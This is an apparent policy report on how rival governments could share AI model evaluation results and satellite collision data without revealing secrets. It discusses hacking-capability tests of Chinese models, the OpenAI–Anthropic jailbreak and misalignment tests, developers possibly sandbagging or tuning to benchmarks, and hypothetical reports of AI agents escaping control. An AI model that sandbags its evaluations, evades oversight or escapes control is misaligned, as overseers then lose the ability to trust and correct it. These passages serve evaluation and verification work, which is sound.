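A government can test a rival's model without the rival's consent if the model can be downloaded. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so American officials can run the models on their own computers without the developers seeing the test questions. CAISI has done this repeatedly. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found the model about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

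Independent tests can reveal things a developer would be unlikely to disclose. When CAISI examined an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, it found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. Independent tests can also contradict a developer's own figures. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse in CAISI's private tests than DeepSeek's technical report suggested. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to well-known public tests, or CAISI may have got less out of an unfamiliar model than its makers could. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right, but the two sides might find out by comparing how they ran the tests, without revealing any private questions.

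CAISI and UK AISI tested another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, within a week of its release on 16 July. Its weights were not yet public, and the way the company hosted it limited the testers to two hacking tests, The Last Ones and ExploitBench. ExploitBench is a public test from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. It gives partial credit for each stage towards taking control of the target. The figure of 76 per cent comes from Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

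| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Attempts that completed The Last Ones | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 for the two best |

The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, poorly defended company network by itself once someone had given it a way in. But the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying any of the attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the table compares what the models can do and is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could get from them.

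Chinese readers could also learn something about American models from the report. It gave averages and did not name the leading models, but this hides little. For example, if an average of 76.2 covered two models and one developer later announced a score of 80, anyone could work out that the other model had scored 72.4.

To compare models that have taken different tests, CAISI puts them on a single scale, using an approach borrowed from educational testing. In its simplest form, a model's odds of solving a task depend on the gap between its ability, a, and the task's difficulty, d:

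odds = 10^((a − d)/400)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. A model whose ability is 400 points above the task's difficulty has a 91 per cent chance, or odds of ten to one in favour. Kimi K3's place on this scale was less certain than the other models' because the testers based it on ExploitBench alone.

The same method could help two governments whose separate secret tests produce scores that can't be compared directly. If each ran its own test on the same few open-weight models and shared the scores, they could align the two scales without revealing any questions. Neither would give away much, since anyone can test those models. A government would reveal something important only if it shared an unreleased model's score.

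The newest result suggests a smaller American lead. On 8 December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's latest model with one that Anthropic had released in June. They performed about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, although neither completed the hardest. UK AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, and it thinks the gap has stayed about the same since. Keeping an American model's score secret may therefore lose most of its value within half a year, because by then a rival can measure a similar ability in its own model. A state that thinks a lead of a few months matters may still want to keep the score secret.

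Moonshot has meanwhile shared a safeguard publicly. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* mostly advertises advances in coding and financial research, but Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it also explains how Moonshot tested the model's skill at writing working attacks and then deliberately reduced it. The Next Web reported that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from training, and that the model's score on one hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33, so the safeguard removed only a small part of the new model's gain. The July test may have prompted the change, but whether or not it did, China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) presented the restraint as a feature of the launch, which suggests that Chinese companies can see some advantage in advertising it.

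China has a harder time testing American models than the United States has testing Chinese ones, because the leading American models are closed. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published a report on tests of both American and Chinese models for risks such as hacking and deception. But Chinese testers can at most use the versions of the closed models that are on sale, with the safeguards switched on, and their questions pass through an American company's servers. The American government can get the same models with the safeguards off. China would therefore gain more than the United States from an exchange of scores, which gives the United States less reason to offer one.

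### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Two competing American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have already tried such an exchange. In the summer of 2025 each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results together on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public interface for developers, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Zeff (2025) describes this as special access in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*.

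Neither company had to hand over its model weights, and both withheld anything they had not released, such as OpenAI's GPT-5. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic also skipped a more powerful version of o3 because it did not work with Anthropic's testing tools. According to a summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, some of Anthropic's tests require the tester to write the beginning of a model's answer, which OpenAI does not let outsiders do.

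The tests exposed specific weaknesses in both companies' models. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at keeping instructions secret but less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to "jailbreaks", requests worded to get round a model's training. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more mistakes. In Anthropic's tests, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped simulated users with requests about drugs or biological weapons far more readily than o3 or the Claude models did. Anthropic rated o3 as better behaved than its own Claude Opus 4 on most measures. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that neither company found a seriously misaligned model.

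OpenAI warned against using the results to rank the models. People looking for weak points in OpenAI's own models had written some of the test conversations, which the company replayed to Claude. A good score showed that Claude did not share those weaknesses, but Claude might have had others that nobody looked for. In one jailbreak test, Claude seemed to do worse than o3 until OpenAI corrected the automated grader's mistakes. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude models to score the answers. Two governments would face the same difficulties with less goodwill to resolve them.

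The companies shared scores and model access while each kept control of its own tests, so neither had to give the other its full set of questions. But the tests ran on the model owner's servers, so the owner could in principle have recorded every question. A government would be unlikely to accept that risk for its secret tests of hacking ability, but it might agree to run them inside sealed hardware or have an outside evaluator run them.

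Shortly after the tests, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying the team had broken the rule against using Claude to improve competing products. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba called the events unrelated, and researchers at both companies said they wanted to repeat the exercise. The companies could cooperate on safety during a commercial dispute partly because they had limited the arrangement to released models and a fixed purpose. Governments can also test a rival company's products this way, but companies can do it less formally. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations of harmful behaviour on several companies' models, including DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

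### Locks on nuclear weapons

Permissive action links stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. The United States began fitting them in the early 1960s, when it had many weapons at bases in Europe and worried that someone might use one without the president's permission. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the idea in a public speech. American experts explained the designs to Soviet colleagues but did not supply working locks or codes, so Soviet engineers had to build their own.

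The disclosure was acceptable because an opponent who understands how this kind of lock works still cannot open it without the code. The early locks also added nothing to a weapon's range or explosive power. The Americans could therefore share the idea while keeping secret the details that might have helped someone bypass their own locks.

Few AI safeguards have both properties. Removing hacking material from training comes close, because an attacker who knows about it cannot easily put the material back without access to the weights. In an open-weight model, though, anyone with enough computing power can try. Describing a filter gives away part of what an attacker needs to get past it. By the same rule, a state could tell a rival that it uses a filter and how it checks that the filter works, but not which words or patterns the filter catches.

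Washington did not share the locks with China or Pakistan. The fear that Pakistan would keep better-controlled weapons at higher readiness resembles the problem with "25 per cent safer", since it concerned how the owner would use a safer weapon. RAND thinks circumstances otherwise tended to favour sharing. Its point about the lack of contact between experts supports Sheehan's case for starting technical conversations before there is anything urgent to share, though it does not show that conversations would have been enough.

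### Missile telemetry under New START

Telemetry is the stream of measurements that a missile sends to the ground during a test flight, such as its acceleration and the performance of its engines. It can reveal a lot. If an analyst knows an engine's thrust, F, and the acceleration, a, that it produces, the mass it is pushing is

m = F/a

A last stage with a thrust of 60,000 newtons and an acceleration of 20 metres per second squared has a mass of 3,000 kilograms. An analyst can estimate the weight of the missile's payload by tracking this mass as the fuel burns.

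The START I treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to share telemetry openly, with limited exceptions, so that each could follow the other's missile development. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, required far less because it did not limit new types of ballistic missile. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the two sides exchanged recordings and other information on up to five missile tests per side per year. They shared data on equal numbers of tests, and each chose which of its own tests to include.

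The treaty thus matched the amount of data shared to what it limited, and it did the same for warheads. New START allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, and inspectors could choose a missile at short notice and count the warheads on it. The host could cover the warheads as long as their number remained visible, so inspectors could check the limit without seeing the design.

Two governments negotiating an AI agreement could follow this rule by first deciding what a test result has to establish. If they had promised to test every new model for dangerous hacking ability before release, a record that the test had taken place, with its date and general method, might be enough. If they had promised not to release a model above a certain level, they would need to know whether it had passed, but not its score. They would have no reason to exchange the test questions in either case. The telemetry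 arrangement is a weaker guide to choosing which results to share. A state that picks its own tests can leave out the most revealing ones. This was tolerable for missiles because New START relied mainly on counting. An AI exchange with no other means of checking would give a misleading picture if each side sent only its best results.

Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 (Breaking Defense, 2026), and the United States responded that June by stopping its provision of telemetry. According to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026), the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American reply to Russia's offer to keep observing its main limits informally. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, warns that the loss of information encourages each side to plan for the worst.

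The simpler launch notices, which Russia had said it would keep sending, continued after the telemetry exchanges stopped. According to Russia's state news agency, TASS, the two governments agreed in June 2023 to keep exchanging these notices, along with notices of major exercises by their strategic forces. A launch notice reveals little and can prevent an immediate misunderstanding, so both sides had reason to keep it even as the treaty failed. The United States and China could put incident alerts and test data into separate agreements, so that the alerts would continue if the exchange of test data broke down.

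## Calculating a shared risk from data neither side reveals

A collision estimate needs precise data from both operators, since each knows its own satellite best, whereas a missile launch notice can leave out almost everything and still be useful. *Achieving Higher-Fidelity Conjunction Analyses Using Cryptography to Improve Information Sharing* (Hemenway, Welser and Baiocchi, 2014) cites a comparison in which the operators' own data cut the average position error for GPS satellites by 88 per cent. But precise data are also what rivals most want to keep from each other.

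Cryptography can, in principle, let two operators calculate the probability that their satellites will collide without revealing their orbits to each other. Related methods might let a government learn how a foreign AI model performed on a test without seeing the model.

### Adding numbers that nobody sees

Secure multi-party computation is a cryptographic method that lets parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to one another. One technique, secret sharing, splits each number into random-looking pieces and gives each piece to a different server. *Interpolation of Satellite Orbital States in the Context of ShareSat* (Varkel, 2026) gives an example with three servers that keeps only the last two digits of any number.

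Operator A has the number 25. It picks two random numbers, 57 and 13, and then a third, 55, so that the total ends in 25 (57 + 13 + 55 = 125). Operator B does the same with 33.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Last two digits of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of A's number | 57 | 13 | 55 | 25 |
| Pieces of B's number | 44 | 30 | 59 | 33 |
| Each server's sum | 1 | 43 | 14 | 58 |

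Each server adds its two pieces and sends only the sum to whoever needs the answer. The three sums add up to 58, which is 25 + 33. Server 1 received 57 and 44, but these are random numbers that contain no information about 25 or 33.

Subtraction works the same way, so the servers can find the relative position of two satellites. Multiplication is harder because multiplying three pieces of one number by three pieces of another produces nine products, and each server can work out only one of them by itself. The servers have to exchange disguised messages to get the other six. Calculating a collision probability takes many multiplications, as well as slower operations such as division, so the servers spend much of their time waiting for each other's messages.

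### Calculating on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on data while it stays encrypted. A toy version of RSA shows the idea:

1. To encrypt a number, cube it and keep the remainder after dividing by 33. The number 2 becomes 8, and 4 becomes 31 (64 − 33).
2. A server that sees only 8 and 31 multiplies them to get 248, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 17.
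3. The owner of the secret key decrypts 17 by raising it to the seventh power and again keeping the remainder. The answer is 8, which is 2 × 4.

The server has multiplied two numbers without learning either. This toy scheme is easy to break and can only multiply. Fully homomorphic schemes can also add, which is enough to do any calculation, but they are slow. In a 2014 report for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, RAND wrote that a calculation using the first such scheme took about a hundred trillion times as long as the same calculation on unencrypted data. DARPA hoped to reduce this to ten million times.

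A later scheme, CKKS, is faster because it works with approximate numbers. Lage and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, adapted it to the collision calculation, which requires high precision. A satellite's coordinates run to millions of metres, so calculating a miss distance to the nearest metre takes about seven accurate digits. The resulting probability also has to be accurate to about one part in 100,000 for an operator to tell 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ from 1.1 × 10⁻⁴.

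The formula also contains an exponential, which a scheme that can only add and multiply has to approximate with a polynomial. In the earlier example of a 200-metre miss, the exponential was e⁻², or 0.135. The first four terms of its textbook series add up to −0.33, which would make the collision probability negative. Seven terms give 0.156, still 15 per cent too high. Designers can choose better polynomials, but each further multiplication takes time and reduces precision.

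### Sharemind and its successor

Secure computation works most naturally with whole numbers, but the collision formula mixes very large numbers with very small ones. Kamm and Willemson (2013), in *Secure Floating-Point Arithmetic and Private Satellite Collision Analysis*, therefore first built arithmetic for decimal numbers of any size. They ran it on Sharemind, a secret-sharing system from the Estonian company Cybernetica, and concluded that calculating a collision probability this way was feasible. According to Cybernetica's *a safer space*, the company produced its first prototype for satellites in 2015 as part of DARPA's programme.

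The European Space Agency now funds a successor, ShareSat, which is meant to be faster and more accurate (Valdma and Veskus, 2025, in *Decade of Advancement*). Operators split their data among three servers, which different organisations should run. The servers reveal only which objects are involved, the collision probability and the time of closest approach. The design assumes that the servers follow the rules and do not combine their pieces of the data.

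Operators usually list a satellite's predicted positions at intervals, such as once a minute, but the closest approach nearly always falls between two entries. ShareSat at first filled the gaps with straight lines. Varkel tested this method for ShareSat by removing known points from real trajectories and estimating them from their neighbours. The straight line was wrong by 15 kilometres on average, because a low satellite travels about 900 kilometres along a curved path in the two minutes between the neighbouring points. A polynomial through four points was off by 22 metres, and one through six points by three centimetres, well within the target of one metre. The servers did all these calculations on secret-shared data.

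ShareSat does not seem to be in regular use. Cybernetica (2025) described it in October as validated in a laboratory, and was looking for a collision-warning service willing to adopt it. A year later the team was still presenting the method at a conference, in *Privacy-Preserving Conjunction Assessment Using Secure Multiparty Computation and Lagrange Interpolation* (Varkel, Veskus and Valdma, 2026). Dan Bogdanov, the company's chief scientific officer, said the project's challenges included building trust between countries as well as the technical work (Cybernetica, 2025).

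### Doing without the three servers

Rivals may struggle to find three organisations they both trust not to collude. *High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities* (Hemenway, Lu and colleagues, 2016) describes a protocol that two operators can run by themselves. Each operator enters its satellite's position, velocity, covariance and radius (*Efficiency Optimizations on Yao's Garbled Circuits and Their Practical Applications*, 2017). The protocol combines a form of secret sharing with garbled circuits, in which one party scrambles the steps of a calculation so that the other can carry them out without understanding the intermediate values.

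The calculation takes a few minutes on an ordinary laptop. The security proof covers operators that follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages. The protocol can attach authentication codes to the messages to make cheating during the calculation harder.

An encrypted calculation that takes a few minutes is fast enough to assess one encounter several days away, but too slow to search for encounters among all satellites. The 15,800 or so working satellites form about 125 million pairs, and at three minutes a pair, one laptop would need about 700 years to check them all. Operators would have to use public orbits to pick out likely encounters, then run the encrypted calculation only on those. This screening would not work for a classified satellite whose orbit is not public.

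Suh and colleagues, at the University of Texas, use two operators and one server. Instead of evaluating the collision formula, the server draws random errors that match the two covariances and counts how often the satellites would hit each other. This is known as Monte Carlo sampling. It avoids the difficult integral but needs many samples. If N is the number of samples and P the collision probability, the typical relative error is

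1/√(N × P)

Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁴ with an error of 10 per cent requires a million samples, and each sample needs its own comparison of encrypted numbers. Suh and colleagues present a design but report no running times, and they leave a detailed security analysis for later.

The server is also a weak point. For each calculation, one operator holds the key to both operators' encrypted data. The server keeps the encrypted data away from that operator, which could otherwise read the other's data. Suh and colleagues therefore assume a politically neutral server, but acknowledge that one may not be available.

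*The Final Security Frontier* (Brandon, Stillman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most realistic hardware test, though for a slightly different task. Spacecraft within 500 kilometres of each other have to calculate safe thruster commands on board. The test used small computers of a radiation-tolerant type, with a link as slow as those on many satellites. The calculation took 7.38 seconds if both spacecraft followed the rules, but 965 seconds, about 130 times as long, with protection against a spacecraft that broke them. Rival states would need that protection, but it made the calculation too slow, because the spacecraft would need an answer within five minutes at most.

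Brandon and colleagues also object that earlier protocols hide too much. They argue that encrypting a satellite's position wastes time because other people can measure it, and that only the covariance needs protecting. Others can measure the present position, but when operators calculate a collision probability days in advance, the predicted position may include a manoeuvre that nobody else knows about, and an operator may have good reason to hide it.

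### False entries and repeated questions

None of these methods can make an operator enter true data. A protocol can reject entries that contradict public observations, as RAND suggested in 2014. This would catch an invented orbit, but not an error of 200 metres, because public orbits are not that precise. An operator could deliberately enter such an error to make its rival waste fuel or to learn something about the rival's satellite.

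RAND concluded that encrypted calculation suits parties who trust each other a moderate amount. They need some trust to rely on the result, but with full trust they could simply exchange data. The United States and China arguably have this moderate trust when it comes to collisions in orbit, since debris would harm both.

The answer also leaks information, even when everyone is honest. In the earlier example, the combined radius R was 10 metres, the standard deviation σ was 100 metres in each direction, and the probability P was 6.8 × 10⁻⁴. An operator that knows these three numbers can turn the formula round to find the miss distance:

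d = σ√(2 ln(R²/(2σ²P))) ≈ 200 m

It then knows that the other satellite will pass somewhere on a circle of that radius around its own. If it asks again with a false position for its own satellite, it gets a second circle, which crosses the first at two points at most. With a third question, it can tell which point is right.

An operator can even find the other side's covariance this way. For small satellites,

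ln P = k − ½ (m − u)ᵀ C′⁻¹ (m − u)

Here u is the position the operator enters and m is the other satellite's true position, both in the conjunction plane. C′ is the combined covariance in that plane, and k is a constant that depends on C′ and the combined radius. The right-hand side is a quadratic function of two coordinates, so it has six coefficients. By entering six well-chosen positions, the operator can therefore work out the other satellite's position, the combined covariance and the combined radius, then subtract its own covariance to get the other side's. It would need answers with enough digits and a rough idea of the other satellite's velocity, which public orbits usually provide.

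The parties could agree to learn only whether the probability exceeds 10⁻⁴. In the same example, the answer is yes when the satellites pass within about 280 metres of each other. Someone searching an area ten kilometres square would need at least 400 questions to cover it, so limiting the number of questions would offer real protection. But an honest operator also needs to ask several times to compare possible manoeuvres, and a yes or no does not tell it how far to move.

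Brandon and colleagues instead add random noise to the thruster command, because they found that one spacecraft could work out the other's covariance from its own command. The noise changes the command by up to about 2 per cent, which thrusters can tolerate. Brandon and colleagues leave open how much a spacecraft could learn from repeated calculations. If each calculation used fresh noise and the inputs stayed the same, averaging 100 results would cut the noise to a tenth.

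### What the encryption relies on

CKKS relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. It uses structured lattices, whose repeating patterns speed up the calculation. The attack that Anthropic published in November 2026 is a quantum algorithm for some structured-lattice problems, so it matters for CKKS. The attack would need a large quantum computer, and users would have to check whether it works for the lattices and key sizes they have chosen, so its publication does not mean that anyone can now read data encrypted with CKKS.

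A rival could store encrypted data and decrypt it years later. By then a satellite's predicted position would be worthless, but the covariance of that prediction might still reveal something about the sensors that tracked the satellite. Secret sharing avoids this problem because the pieces held by one server contain no information about the secret, no matter how much computing power a rival has. But the operators and servers have to protect the messages between them with ordinary encryption, and a rival could record those messages too.

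### Testing a model inside sealed hardware

Suppose a Chinese company will not hand over its model and an American institute will not reveal its hacking test. They could run the test in a secure enclave, a part of a processor designed to keep its contents hidden even from the owner of the machine:

1. Both sides inspect the testing program and agree on what it may reveal, such as a single score.
2. The enclave loads the program, and the chip signs a digital fingerprint of it. Both sides can check from the signature that nobody has changed the program.
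3. The company sends its model's weights and the institute sends its questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
4. The program runs the test, releases the score and erases everything else.

In 2014 RAND described a simpler relative of this method, in which both parties watch a computer that starts clean and wipe it afterwards.

Zhu and colleagues found in 2024 that the enclave protection on Nvidia's H100 chips slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7 per cent. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, ran standard safety tests in an enclave on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. This shows that the method works for a model anyone can download, but persuading a company to load a secret model is much harder.

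Rivals would have more trouble trusting the chip. Nvidia is an American company, so Chinese officials would have to believe that Washington could not get the keys its chips use to sign. American officials would have the same doubts about a Chinese chip. It also matters where the machine is kept. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which extracts secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves by tapping the computer's memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. A company that hosted the test might be able to steal the questions, and an institute that hosted it might be able to steal the model. The two sides would probably need to guard the machine together, as in RAND's version, as well as trust the chip.

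A sealed test also hides grading mistakes. When OpenAI tested Claude in 2025, it had to correct errors made by the automated grader, which nobody would have noticed if an enclave had released only a score. The program could release a few answers for checking, but each would reveal something about the model or the test. Hacking tests are especially awkward because the enclave would also have to contain the simulated network that the model works through.

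An enclave also doesn't stop a company from submitting a weaker model than its best one. This is the same problem as the false satellite position, but it is harder to detect because outsiders have no equivalent of radar for observing an unreleased model.

### Proving a score without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. RAND's example is a country that wants to show it has only ten missiles in a hundred silos without revealing which silos are full. An inspector chooses one silo to open, the country shuffles its missiles out of sight, and the inspector chooses again. After many rounds, about a tenth of the opened silos should have contained a missile, but the inspector still doesn't know which silos are full.

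The number of rounds depends on how small a lie the inspector wants to catch. In 100 rounds, a country with ten missiles would show about 10, give or take 3, and a country with twenty would show about 20, give or take 4. Distinguishing ten missiles from eleven with similar confidence would take roughly 8,000 rounds.

An AI company could prove a model's score mathematically. It would first publish a fingerprint of the weights, which commits it to one model without revealing the model. It would then run the test and produce a proof that the model with that fingerprint gave those answers. The government could check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip. But the company has to see the questions to run the model, so this method keeps only the model secret, while an enclave can also keep the test secret.

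These proofs take far longer to produce than the answers themselves. In 2024 Sun, Li and Zhang, at the University of Waterloo, introduced zkLLM, a system that could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes per answer, proving a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions would take more than ten days on one machine. It would take much longer for a hacking test, in which the model writes far more text, or for the leading models, which are much larger. A company could instead prove a random sample of the answers. If it had faked 10 per cent of all the answers, a sample of 30 would include at least one fake with a probability of 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent.

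Many proof systems, including zkLLM, rely on elliptic curves, and some experts suspect that the weaknesses announced in December 2026 are in these curves. If someone broke the curve a proof system uses, a company might be able to forge a score.

### Comparing warheads without seeing them

Arms inspectors face a similar problem when a country promises to dismantle nuclear warheads. They need to know that the objects it dismantles are real warheads, but the design is secret. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to compare an object with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

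The inspectors send neutrons through each object and count how many arrive at detectors on the other side. Normally the counts would form an image of the inside. To prevent this, the host country secretly loads each detector beforehand with a count that cancels the image. If T neutrons would pass through the genuine warhead to a given detector, and M is an agreed total, the host loads M − T. When I neutrons then pass through the object under test, the detector shows

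(M − T) + I

If the object matches the warhead, I equals T apart from random variation, and every detector shows about M, so the inspectors see a flat, uninformative picture. If the object is a fake, the differences between I and T show up.

The host could try to cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the host has to prepare two identical sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set to use on the genuine warhead and which on the other object. If the host has loaded one set for the fake, the inspectors have a one-in-two chance of using it on the genuine warhead, where the mismatch would show. The host's chance of escaping detection in all of ten trials is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. In 2016 Glaser, Goldston and colleagues showed that the method could tell apart different arrangements of metal cubes, which stood in for warheads.

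The two sides need to agree on a genuine warhead for comparison, such as one that the inspectors pick from a deployed missile, but not on how dangerous a warhead is. Neutrons behave the same way for both sides, and changing a warhead's materials or their arrangement changes the neutron count.

### No agreed formula for a dangerous model

The collision probability is also a physical quantity with an agreed formula. Operators may disagree about a satellite's size or the threshold for moving it, but they can settle these numbers in advance. There is no such formula for whether an AI model is dangerous, so two governments would first have to agree on what to calculate.

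Even for one test, small choices can change the answer. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one attempt out of ten. If its true success rate is 10 per cent and each attempt is independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in n attempts is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 10 per cent for one attempt, 65 per cent for ten and 96 per cent for thirty. A government could call the model unreliable or dangerous depending on how many attempts it thinks an attacker would make. It would also have to decide which tools to give the model, whether the simulated network should have active defenders, and how to combine the result with tests of other abilities. Encryption can keep the inputs to such a calculation secret, but a government would still have to make these choices.

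Governments could check only whether two models are the same, as the inspectors do with warheads, without judging whether either is dangerous. A company could publish a fingerprint of the model it tested and later prove that the model it sells has the same fingerprint. This would show that the company had not swapped the models, whatever the test measured. But changing even one weight would completely change the fingerprint, so every routine update would look like a different model. The neutron method tolerates small differences between warheads because they barely change the neutron counts. With AI, the two governments would have to agree on how much a company may change a model before having to test it again.

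## Passing data through a third party

Rivals that distrust both each other and the encryption could give their data to an intermediary, a third party that passes on only an agreed product. Secure computation is meant to make an intermediary unnecessary, but it doesn't provide a person who can see the data, spot an odd entry and ask about it. The drawback of using an intermediary is that someone who sees the data can also leak it.

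### What an intermediary does with the data

Suppose the United States and China each send an intermediary a full account of every AI agent that escapes control. The intermediary could delete the model's name and the method of escape, then forward the rest. It could publish only a combined figure, such as the number of escapes in a year. Or it could compare a government's report with the developer's records and tell the other government only whether they match.

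Combining data works badly when only two countries contribute. If the intermediary announces 14 escapes in total and the United States reported nine, American officials know China reported five. With ten countries contributing, they would know only that the other nine reported five in total. A purely US–Chinese intermediary would have to rely on deleting and checking, or invite other countries to contribute, partly to make it harder to tell which country reported what.

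Neither rival will hand over much unless it is confident that the other does not secretly control the intermediary's staff, money or computers. Both need a written rule on what the intermediary may release, and a way to check that it follows the rule. It also helps if the intermediary collects very little, because that leaves less to steal. These conditions can conflict. An office with staff from both countries is hard for either to control in secret, but it also gives each country a chance to place a spy there.

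### A data pool for competing satellite operators

Three competing satellite companies, Intelsat, Inmarsat and SES, founded the Space Data Association in 2009 and registered it in the Isle of Man. Its members send their satellites' predicted paths, including planned manoeuvres, to a data centre that the American software company Analytical Graphics built for the association. The centre converts the files to a common format, compares the paths, and warns the operators if their satellites will pass too close to each other.

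The members have commercial reasons to be careful with this data. A planned move can show, for example, that a company is about to serve a new market or is replacing a failing satellite. The association's contract allows members to use the data only for safe flight and for dealing with radio interference, and a member harmed by a breach can sue.

This arrangement suits companies that do similar business and accept the jurisdiction of the same courts. No court could make the US Space Force or the Chinese army pay damages for misusing each other's data, so enforcing a contract between them would depend on the threat of ending the exchange.

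An association also helps only with its members' satellites. The AMOS Conference's *International SSA Data Providers and Satellite Owner/Operators Workshop*, a summary of a meeting in Hawaii in September 2025, describes an operator that found 1,600 satellites in the region where it flew its own. It had no contact details for about half of them. It emailed the roughly 60 operators it could identify, and eight replied.

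### TraCSS and its budget

TraCSS, the Commerce Department's new warning service, is an intermediary between the US military's sensors and the world's satellite operators. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Frequently Asked Questions*, the military will keep tracking objects and maintaining the authoritative catalogue. It will run its own warning service in parallel for now, but will eventually stop providing routine warnings. The handover would free the Space Force from "being the Call Center for Space Safety for the whole world", in the words of an expert quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Adjusts as Commerce Cuts Space Traffic Management Program*.

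A company may find it easier to register with a foreign commerce ministry than with a foreign military. But TraCSS is only a limited intermediary, because the sender's own government runs it and decides what it releases. Although it can protect American secrets, China has no particular reason to trust it with Chinese ones.

The Office of Space Commerce's *Traffic Coordination System for Space* (2026) reports that the system grew from 17 pilot users in February 2026 to 94 in December. Those 94 users together had more than 15,635 satellites in orbit. That is close to ESA's count of all working satellites, though the two figures probably do not cover quite the same things. Fourteen governments also have accounts, including Brazil, Germany, Israel and Singapore, but China and Russia do not. The accounts are read-only, but one would still give China the full CDMs for its satellites, including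 the covariances.

Jewett (2026) reported in *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'* that TraCSS was supposed to be fully operational by January 2026 but was still in pilot mode in late August because of uncertainty over its budget. An industry source told FedScoop that the system was already essentially operational and that it was unclear why the Office of Space Commerce would not say so (*Space commerce official says TraCSS work continues despite budget uncertainty*).

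President Trump ordered the move to a civil agency in 2018, but his second administration has twice tried to stop paying for it. It argued that private firms had shown they could do the job, according to *Final FY2026 NASA/NOAA Appropriations Bill Clears Senate, White House is Next*. Congress disagreed and gave the Office of Space Commerce $52.5 million for 2026. SpaceNews' *House bill restores funding for TraCSS* reports that the administration asked for $11 million for 2027 and proposed to store the test version of TraCSS "for historical reference" while it planned a new structure. But the office's director, Taylor Jordan, told a House hearing that the work would continue under the request.

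In May the House Appropriations Committee approved $50 million instead. The Senate committee released its own bill on 12 November, when the full House had still not passed the House version (Smith, 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*). Until Congress settles the matter, federal agencies depend on temporary funding, which runs to 11 December (*Legislative Checklist 119th Congress*, 2026).

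Operators may also have to pay for safety information. An executive order in December 2025 removed the requirement that the government provide basic safety information free of charge, and officials have been studying user fees, although the office's website still promises a free service worldwide. One argument against a fee is that warnings also protect operators that don't buy them. If a foreign operator went without warnings to save money and had a collision, American operators would also suffer from the debris.

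### The UN expert group

An expert group under the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space is trying to get governments to share more tracking information. The United Arab Emirates proposed the group in July 2025 and chairs it. The members first met in person in Vienna in February 2026, after two online sessions, and their results are due in 2028. According to Breaking Defense, the agenda includes common data formats, better coordination between tracking systems and regular forums for exchanging information.

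The Americans want practical arrangements that help operators reach each other, and officials say they most hope to engage China. At the time of the Hawaii meeting, China still shared neither predicted paths nor manoeuvre plans, though participants hoped it would do so for its new constellations. Participants said the existing ways of communicating with China took too much work to handle many more satellites.

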